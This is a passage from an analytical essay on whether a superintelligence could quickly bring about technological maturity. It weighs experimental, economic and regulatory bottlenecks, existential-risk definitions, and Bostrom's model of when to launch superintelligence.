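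The estimate of the return to research may also be out of date. It uses a 2024 figure for algorithmic progress, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, each unit of research effort produces less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

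*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how efficiently AI can do a research task from the share of tasks it can do at all, and its model assumes that this share never reaches 100 percent. The distinction is useful for interpreting today's productivity figures. If people must still do a twentieth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole by at most a factor of 20. The assumption that AI can never do every task is much less suitable for a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms people in virtually all domains.

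Software is also an unusually easy case, because an AI can often check within hours whether a change made a program faster. Cunningham and colleagues think progress might accelerate in such easily checked tasks without accelerating in messier ones. An AI that became extremely good at improving algorithms might still be a mediocre biologist. Measurements of AI research are therefore mainly evidence about how soon a superintelligence might arrive, and very weak evidence about how quickly it could then cure ageing or design a space probe, since S begins only once the superintelligence exists.

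## Allowing for experiments, construction and adoption

A researcher who thinks a million times faster than anyone else still has to wait for cells to divide and concrete to set. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on its fifth premise, that a superintelligence could also shorten the physical steps of research. Several writers doubt this.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly thinks inventions are inevitable once their prerequisites exist, but he doesn't expect a superintelligence to deliver many of them at once. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagined people recognizing the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

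Kelly was replying to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, an organization that studied advanced AI. In the scenario, an AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold and orders some from online laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly objected that nobody could find out how cells age by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data isn't in them. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the thing it represents, but scientists still have to check it against the real thing, which happens at its normal speed.

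Kelly also accepted that a superintelligence would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and would ask questions no human would. So he was mainly arguing against instant results, whereas Bostrom claims only that they would come soon. If a superintelligence took 30 years to cure ageing, both could say they had been right. Kelly (2017) later went further, saying that several assumptions have no evidence behind them, including the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

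In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. Its predictions could replace many future experiments because it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades.

### How much waiting limits the speed-up

Let p be the share of research time that goes on thinking, and let s be the factor by which a superintelligence speeds up the thinking. If everything else takes as long as before, then

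speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run in parallel. If p is 0.8, research can never go more than five times as fast, however large s becomes, because the other fifth of the original time remains.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit |
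|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A fivefold speed-up would reduce 5,000 years of research to 1,000, which nobody would call soon. Bostrom's fifth premise adds another factor, r, for how much faster the physical steps become:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

In the earlier example of 4,500 years of thinking and 500 of waiting, an infinitely fast thinker would finish in 25 years if r were 20. It could reach an r of 20 by running a fifth as many experiments and completing each one four times as fast.

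Nobody has measured p for science as a whole. It depends on the time along the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. You couldn't work it out from timesheets, because a biologist whose cells are growing overnight can spend the evening thinking about something else.

p would also change once thinking became cheap. Researchers often run an experiment because it is quicker than working out the answer. A superintelligence that could do a century of thinking in an afternoon might prefer to work out the answer, and then the physical share would shrink. If p started at 0.8 and extra thought made nine-tenths of the physical work unnecessary, the limit would rise from fivefold to 50-fold.

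Long chains are the hardest case for telescoping. Suppose that reaching some capability takes 100 generations of tools, each needed to build the next. At six months per generation the chain takes 50 years, and at one week it takes about two. Building a thousand more laboratories wouldn't help, since those working on generation 40 would all be waiting for generation 39. A superintelligence could speed up the chain only by shortening the cycle or skipping some generations. Skipping may often be possible, because human engineers build many intermediate versions just to learn what goes wrong.

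### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem in whole economies. In Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, every task is essential, and doing one task very well can't make up for doing another badly. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019 and showed that bottlenecks may limit growth even when machines do most tasks, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

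Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output from the others stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here v is the share of the economy's output that those tasks account for, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is ½, the multiplier is 1/(1 − v), the same as the limit in the bottleneck formula with v in place of p. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. With that value, output would rise by 19 percent if machines took over all cognitive work, which is worth about a third of output.

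That 19 percent assumes that none of the resources the machines free move to the remaining tasks. If all of them could do those tasks equally well, the same model would give a gain of about 78 percent, which is four times as large but still small for a machine of infinite ability.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than on the old trend if AI continues past patterns of automation. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists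 and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

The simulations depend on some shaky inputs. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had performed in each period, and they used introspection to choose the rate at which people improve at their work.

Historical evidence supports them better. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Charles Jones's recent work, points out that income per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870. Neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity hasn't risen nearly as much.

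This record may be a poor guide to a superintelligence. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are a weak link today, but making them is a kind of thinking, which a superintelligence would by definition do better than people. Only the physical and social weak links would remain, and some of these have little to do with technological maturity. For example, Jones and Tonetti include running a kindergarten in the work that people may keep doing for decades, but a civilization could have a cure for ageing and self-replicating probes while people still taught its small children.

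Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same approach to research itself. In his model, the speed of research depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The laboratory can move a fixed budget between tasks. Suppose people do everything at first and AI then takes over 80 percent of the tasks at no cost. If extra effort on one task can't make up at all for less on another, research goes five times as fast. If it can to a moderate degree (σ of ½), research goes 25 times as fast, partly because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks. But money buys more experiments, not faster ones, so the model is better suited to a field where many experiments can run at once than to a long chain of tools.

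### Amodei's century of biology in a decade

The best-known forecast that takes these limits into account is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who trained in biology and neuroscience. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

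Amodei lists five limits on those returns. First, events in the outside world happen at their own speed, as Kelly said, and experiments often have to be done one after another. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but not the data to choose between them. Third, some systems are too chaotic to predict. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Fourth, human laws and habits slow things down. Fifth, the laws of physics can't be broken. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

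For biology, he predicts that such an AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

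The CRISPR example is less clear than Amodei suggests. For much of those 25 years, nobody knew what the sequences did. Researchers only showed in 2007 that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, by exposing bacteria to viruses and seeing which survived. A smarter biologist might have thought of that experiment a decade earlier, but would still have had to run it.

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could achieve 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years in one, even though the first would be at least as large a speed-up. He explains that experiments and hardware involve an unavoidable delay, but that beyond this delay a great deal of work could be done in parallel. A five-year delay would rule out a century of progress in one year but would hardly matter to a millennium of progress in ten. That would help Bostrom's claim, which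 is about millennia. But the delay would keep growing if each further century of progress added more steps that had to be done in sequence.

Clinical trials are one of the most familiar delays. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A standard rule for planning a trial supports him. To detect a treatment's effect reliably, each group needs about

n = 16 × (spread / effect)²

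patients, where the spread is the standard deviation of the outcome between patients. If the effect is a tenth of the spread, each group needs 1,600 people. If it is as large as the spread, each group needs only 16. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months, by Amodei's count, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough.

A small trial can still take a long time. A cure for ageing might show its benefit within a year or two, but a two-year trial would not reveal whether it caused cancer after 15 years. Amodei says ageing research may most need reliable biomarkers, measurements that show early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Researchers would first have to establish that the biomarkers predict how long people live.

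Amodei's forecast covers far less than technological maturity. One of Bostrom's standard examples of mature technology is copying minds into computers. Amodei thinks this is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within the 5 to 10 years he considers. The AI he describes is also much less capable than some possible superintelligences. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, a commenter asks how anyone could be confident that a much smarter AI would find no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he describes.

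### How much slow adoption matters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society and the economy much more slowly, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

Invention is distinct from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, in which people widely adopt the product. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, making a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own pace, and a better model doesn't necessarily make law firms decide any faster.

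Radiology is good evidence for the weak-link models. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would overtake them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did in 2016. The weak-link models would predict roughly this, because reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's job. But each of the clinic's AI models does a narrow task, so the case is little guide to the effects of a machine that could do the whole job.

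Most of diffusion doesn't matter for Bostrom's claim, because maturity depends on what a civilization can do, not on how many people use the technology. If a working treatment for ageing took 30 years to reach every hospital, the delay would matter a great deal to patients but would add nothing to S.

Adoption does affect maturity when engineers learn from use. Aircraft became very safe partly because investigators studied decades of accidents, many of which involved combinations of faults that no test had included. If engineers need a billion hours of flight to find the rarest faults, slow adoption delays the development of safer aircraft. A civilization could fly those hours with automated aircraft and no passengers, but it would have to build the aircraft first.

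Regulators can also delay research, for example by refusing permission for human trials. An outright ban wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim, but ordinary caution is harder to discount, because any civilization that cares about its patients will test medicines on them carefully.

### Learning more from each experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Singularity Institute, thinks people greatly underestimate how much a superintelligence could learn from a little data. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, a civilization of brilliant people slowly receives images from a larger universe and works out much of that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

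He is careful to say "hypothesis". At the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of one part in a billion, too small for any webcam to detect. A superintelligence might think of relativity from three frames, but it would need a much more precise measurement to know whether relativity was true, though it would have a big advantage in knowing which measurement to make.

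That advantage can be very large. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely hypotheses is true. A researcher who tests them one at a time may need nearly a million experiments. If she can design each experiment so that half the remaining hypotheses predict one result and half predict the other, she needs only 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Intelligence can't reduce the average much below 20, because a yes-or-no result eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities. She could do better only if she already had reason to think some hypotheses more likely than others, or if each experiment had more than two possible results.

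*Think Twice* (2013), a detailed reply to Kelly, suggests that a superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what people would learn from a thousand. As evidence that a little information can be enough, it cites research in which people recognized three-quarters of the faces in a set of images only 12 by 14 pixels. This example is weak because people can recognize a blurred face thanks to the thousands of sharp ones they have seen, and nobody has comparable experience with reversing ageing.

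Another part of the reply is that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, run more of them in parallel, and choose better ones. Faster instruments have sometimes sped up research enormously. The Human Genome Project took 13 years to sequence the first human genome, and a laboratory can now sequence one within a day. Researchers can't make a human cell divide much faster than about once a day, but they can sometimes study the same question in bacteria that divide every 20 minutes.

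Parallel work can shorten some chains. If an experiment has ten possible results, a rich laboratory could start the follow-ups to all ten without waiting to see which result occurs. Working three steps ahead this way would take 1,000 follow-ups, nearly all of them useless. The approach also fails when a step needs something that the previous step makes, as in the chain of 100 tools.

Simulation could replace many experiments where scientists already know the relevant laws. Engineers test aircraft wings on computers before they build any, because the equations of airflow are well established. The physics underlying a living cell is also known, but using it to calculate the behaviour of trillions of atoms would take far more computing power than anyone has. Simplified models need less, but biologists have to check them against real cells, as Kelly said. Once a model has proved reliable in a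 few hundred varied cases, they can use it for millions of others without checking every prediction.

### Machines that build machines

Construction may be easier to speed up than biology, because it doesn't require waiting for cells to grow or watching patients for years. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think that AI directing human workers could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with present physical technology a robot economy could build a copy of itself about once a year. They think very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

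Anything that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in 20 years. If it doubled every month, the same growth would take 20 months. An answer in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) argued similarly that, in molecular manufacturing, the time needed to place every atom would no longer be an obstacle if machines could copy themselves.

People have come close to doubling output in about a year. American factories built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is a doubling roughly every 16 months. But they did this by taking workers, metal and machine tools from other industries. A robot economy would have to expand every industry at once, including mining and electricity.

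Weak links can therefore slow robot production too. If factories can double everything in a year except computer chips, and chip plants take five years to double, the supply of chips will soon limit how many robots can be built. A superintelligence might design robots that need fewer chips or find a faster way to make chips. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of yearly doubling is reasonable for an economy that has dealt with such problems, but nobody has yet built a factory that makes all of its own parts.

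Kelly is right that a superintelligence would need a collider, but it might be able to build one faster than people have. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, received approval for the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first sent protons around it in 2008. The tunnel already existed, so most of those 14 years went on designing, paying for, making and installing magnets and detectors. Robots could probably do much of that work sooner, and a superintelligence could have the analysis ready before the first collision.

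### Mathematics, enzymes and automated laboratories

Fields differ in how much of their research time goes to experiments, and mathematics needs no laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

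In this field p is close to 1, so faster thinking leads almost directly to faster results. The results still have to be checked. If a mathematician needs a week to check each manuscript by hand, checking all 722 would take about 14 years of work. A computer can verify a Lean proof on its own, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. A superintelligence could do that too, because it consists of thinking.

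In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters). But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026). If the group is right, Claude's contribution came after years of human research. The case would then be poor evidence that AI can make discoveries without such work, and we couldn't use it to estimate how much AI speeds up a discovery from beginning to end.

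Automated laboratories are the most direct attempt to shorten the physical steps. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40 percent compared with the previous best method. Running the tests one after another, at an hour each, would have taken more than four years. But the laboratory ran thousands at a time, so the model needed six rounds of design and testing.

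This is good evidence that parallel trials work in a favourable case. The reactions take hours, they fit in tiny wells on a plastic plate, and a machine can measure how much protein each one makes. Trials of a treatment for ageing have none of these advantages. The result was also an improvement to an existing process, and people still handled the reagents.

An earlier automated laboratory had a different problem. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials, reported 41 new compounds after 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that it had found no new materials. The laboratory's software had often misread X-ray patterns and mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots had done the physical work quickly, but the analysis was unreliable. A superintelligence would probably have read the patterns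 correctly, but it would have had to heat the powders for just as long.

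## Using the claim in long-run forecasts and decisions

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they extend, but if Bostrom is right, some forecasts about technology become more accurate. If he is right, capabilities that seemed to matter only to distant descendants may also matter to people alive today. How much changes depends on which part of his claim a forecaster accepts.

### A destination that is easier to forecast than the route

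Predictability does not always fall with distance in time. Bostrom's example is the traveller whose position is unpredictable after one hour but predictable after five. The same could be true of technology. Suppose a forecaster is 95 percent sure that research will produce a cure for ageing within 200 years, but has no idea when. She can give only a 47.5 percent chance that the cure will exist in 100 years, but she can be 95 percent confident that it will exist at any date more than 200 years away.

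Humanity might also never reach technological maturity. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the less likely it is that humanity stays between the minimum technology it needs to survive and technological maturity. If it has a 10 percent chance of leaving that range in each century, its chance of still being there after 5,000 years is about 0.5 percent. If six exits in ten lead to maturity and four to ruin, a forecaster can be almost certain that humanity will leave the range within that time, but only about 60 percent confident that it will reach maturity.

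Telescoping would also make the dates of many inventions depend on when superintelligence arrives. Suppose that each of ten technologies has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2100. If the chances are independent, there is about a 3 percent chance that none arrives and about a six in a million chance that all ten do. If all ten would follow soon after superintelligence and none would come without it, there is a 70 percent chance that none arrives and a 30 percent chance that all ten do. A planner who treats the ten forecasts as independent will prepare for about three of the technologies to arrive, an outcome that telescoping makes unlikely.

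### Plans that span a lifetime

A 30-year-old who thinks a cure for ageing is 300 years away has no reason to consider it when she saves for retirement. But suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving within 30 years and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of producing a cure within 20 years of its arrival. She then has at least a 20 percent chance of seeing the cure by age 80, if she lives that long. Her estimate that human researchers would need 300 years has almost no effect on this result.

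The other 80 percent matters too, so she would be foolish to stop saving. But a pension fund that promises an income for life has reason to ask what it would owe if many of its members stopped ageing. The same reasoning applies to any commitment based on the assumption that certain technologies are centuries away.

### The urn of inventions

Dangerous technologies might also arrive close together. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

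Bostrom illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that Leo Szilard had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not warn other physicists without spreading the secret, and students would soon be able to work it out. A government might close physics departments or confiscate glass, but a few people would still make bombs, and some of them would use them.

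According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone opposes, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People and states also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade.

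Black balls include more than weapons that anyone can build. A military technology might give such a large advantage to whoever strikes first that rival states could hardly avoid war. A profitable process might do terrible damage to the environment while each user had a reason to continue. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

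Bostrom's remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance, including, for some black balls, constant surveillance of everyone. A commenter discussing *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that critics often miss the conditions Bostrom attaches to this. He writes that the strength of this reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also accepts that a system that can watch everyone could itself lead to permanent repression.

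### What happens when the balls come out faster

Telescoping could reduce the danger from a black ball if the defence is another technology. Suppose a tool for making deadly viruses would normally arrive 50 years before a way to stop them, and each year in between carries a 1 percent risk of devastation, for a total risk of 39 percent. If a superintelligence makes research 200 times faster, the gap shrinks to three months and the risk to about 0.25 percent.

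But some defences are laws and treaties, and making those may not speed up at the same rate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first bomb. Suppose that ten dangerous technologies each carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of devastation until governments agree on controls, that each agreement takes 25 years, and that governments can negotiate only one at a time. If the technologies arrive 25 years apart, the total risk is 22 percent. If they all arrive together, the last remains uncontrolled for 250 years and the total risk is 75 percent.

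A superintelligence might help states negotiate. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom suggests that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals people intend, could help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. The danger of compressing technological progress into a short period therefore depends heavily on whether states can reach agreements faster as research speeds up.

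### Choosing the order of inventions

Governments may be able to influence which technologies come first, even if they can't keep a dangerous capability away forever. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that protect against them. A laboratory that follows this principle might work on broad vaccines before tools for redesigning viruses.

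People can apply the principle without knowing every future invention, as long as they can sometimes tell which of two technologies is more protective and can influence when each one arrives. Both are hard. For instance, research on how viruses spread may help a vaccine designer and a terrorist equally.

Telescoping would shorten the delay needed to change the order in which technologies arrive, but it would also leave less time to arrange that delay. If a dangerous technology would normally arrive 50 years before its defence, someone would have to delay it for 50 years for the defence to come first, but if telescoping cut the gap to three months, a three-month delay would be enough. A single cautious organization that controlled the only superintelligence could perhaps manage this by having it develop the defence first. If twenty competing organizations each had a superintelligence, the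 least cautious of them might decide the order.

Bostrom argues that humanity needs more technology, better coordination and more insight on the path to maturity, but that more of one without the others can be harmful. He compares humanity's present situation to a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket used just enough fuel to hover, it would stay up longer but eventually crash. He concludes that humanity should look for a safe trajectory, but says nobody knows how to calculate one.

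### Catastrophe defined by technological maturity

Bostrom also uses maturity to define the worst kind of failure. An existential risk threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. His 2013 paper divides these risks into four classes.

| Class | Is maturity reached? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | An engineered disease kills everyone |
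| Permanent stagnation | No, though humanity survives | A world regime blocks new technology forever |
| Flawed realization | Yes, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes, with good prospects that are later lost | A hostile alien civilization destroys ours |

"Humanity" here means any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it would include descendants who were no longer of our species. Bostrom says extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive classes, while the other two require a judgment about what is valuable.

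He estimates how much could be lost in such a catastrophe by counting the years of life the future might hold. He puts the lower bound for biological humans at 10³⁴ life-years, assuming that one planet per thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years.

His lower bound for emulated minds is 10⁵⁴ life-years. It assumes that one star can power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a brain needs 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over five billion years, that comes to

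10²⁵ × 5 × 10⁹ = 5 × 10³⁴ life-years per star

A single star running emulations would therefore provide more life-years than biological humans could get from the whole accessible universe. The difference depends entirely on whether emulated minds have experiences that matter, which engineering could not establish.

On these assumptions, even a tiny reduction in risk has a huge expected value. Bostrom starts with 10¹⁶ future lives of ordinary length on Earth alone. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay critical of this reasoning, traces the extraordinary moral weight some people give extinction back to Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*.

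For someone who reasons in this way, the speed of telescoping matters little in itself and is important mainly because it changes the risks along the way. If the value of the future accumulates evenly over a billion years, reaching maturity 5,000 years late loses 0.0005 percent of it. One extra percentage point of extinction risk loses 2,000 times as much in expectation. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context.

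### Whether the definition assumes one ideal of the future

A billion people could live peacefully on Earth for a billion years with roughly today's technology, curing many diseases and writing good books but never settling another planet. Under Bostrom's definition, this would be permanent stagnation, in the same category as human extinction.

The philosopher Émile Torres objected to this in a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, arguing that the definition makes control over nature and economic productivity central to humanity's purpose, even though the same attitude to nature helped cause the environmental crisis. Cremer and Kemp similarly object that the field has built its idea of catastrophe around a vision of the future that most people don't share.

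One of two possible replies in Bostrom's 2013 paper is that the definition of an existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad. He allows that one might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. But he also recommends, as a rule of thumb, maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The reply fits poorly with this rule, because anyone who follows it will treat the peaceful billion years as a failure.

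His better reply is that people should keep their options open because they may be badly mistaken about what is valuable. They should therefore aim for a future whose inhabitants have more knowledge, better judgment and greater powers than we do. A mature civilization could settle the galaxy or choose to live simply, but permanent stagnation would rule out settlement.

This is a strong argument for not closing off technology forever, but a weaker one for pursuing all of it. Some options disappear once a capability exists. For example, a society that can read and alter everybody's motives may be unable to guarantee that nobody will do so. Bostrom partly allows for this by adding that people's values must not be corrupted along the way. With that condition, he is recommending reaching maturity wisely. A critic could accept this and still deny that the peaceful billion years would be a catastrophe.

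### Bostrom's case for launching soon

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers only what would be best for people now alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within roughly a century unless medicine improves greatly.

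His simplest model has two numbers. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which is about 0.07 percent a year. When the yearly risk of death is constant, average remaining life is one divided by that risk, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

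(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit on x would be 33 percent. Better lives after the launch would raise both limits.

A launch that pays off at 97 percent risk may still be worth postponing if waiting makes it safer. Bostrom therefore adds a risk that falls as safety research advances. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ the present yearly death rate of 1/40, and m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

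t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

In later versions of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. Bostrom summarizes the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

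### If rejuvenation takes decades

Every delay in these models comes before the launch, so they assume perfect telescoping in medicine.

In a note to his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a civilization as technologically mature if it could "easily and quickly" develop and deploy the relevant technologies. A civilization with a powerful enough superintelligence might therefore qualify before anyone had received a treatment for ageing. For patients, the time from launch until the treatment reaches them, including trials and distribution, matters more than the date of maturity.

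Call this time D, and suppose that people go on dying at the present rate of 1/40 a year until then. The share still alive after D years is e^(−D/40), so life expectancy after a successful launch is

V = 40 + 1,360 × e^(−D/40)

The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/V. Replacing m₁ with 1/V in Bostrom's formula gives the best wait before launching. The figures below for delays after launch use Bostrom's assumptions, but he does not calculate them himself. The last column assumes a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

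| Years from launch to rejuvenation (D) | Life expectancy if launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk, future discounted at 3% a year | Best wait before launching, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | 8 months |
| 10 | 1,099 years | 96% | 31% | 9 months |
| 50 | 430 years | 91% | 5% | 16 months |
| 100 | 152 years | 74% | 0.3% | 3.3 years |
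| 200 | 49 years | 19% | Almost 0 | 16 years |

Without discounting, a delay of ten years hardly matters, and even 50 years lowers the limit by only six percentage points, because the few who survive to be treated gain so many years that they raise the average enormously. Kelly's view that experiments take years therefore does little to weaken Bostrom's conclusion, though a delay of two centuries would weaken it greatly.

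The limit falls much faster for people who care less about the distant future. The fourth column uses the 3 percent discount rate that Bostrom treats as a medium case. At that rate, a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as a year now. The highest acceptable risk is 44 percent with no delay and 5 percent with a 50-year delay. For these people, the speed of medical research after the launch may matter most in the calculation.

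Assuming a constant death rate also makes long delays look better than they would be. At that rate, 8 percent of people now alive would still be living in 100 years. The real share would be far smaller, because old people die at much higher rates than young people. If it were 1 percent, the limit for a 100-year delay would be about 26 percent instead of 74 percent.

Medical progress without superintelligence also affects how much risk is acceptable. If human researchers would cure ageing in 50 years on their own, people now alive could expect 430 more years without any launch. The highest acceptable risk would then fall from 97 to 69 percent if superintelligence delivered the cure immediately, and to 61 percent if it took ten years after launch. The benefit of launching depends on how much sooner the cure comes, and telescoping is supposed to provide that speedup. Bostrom recognizes that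 a medical breakthrough would justify waiting longer, and models a fall in the death rate before launch, but he does not estimate how likely a breakthrough is.

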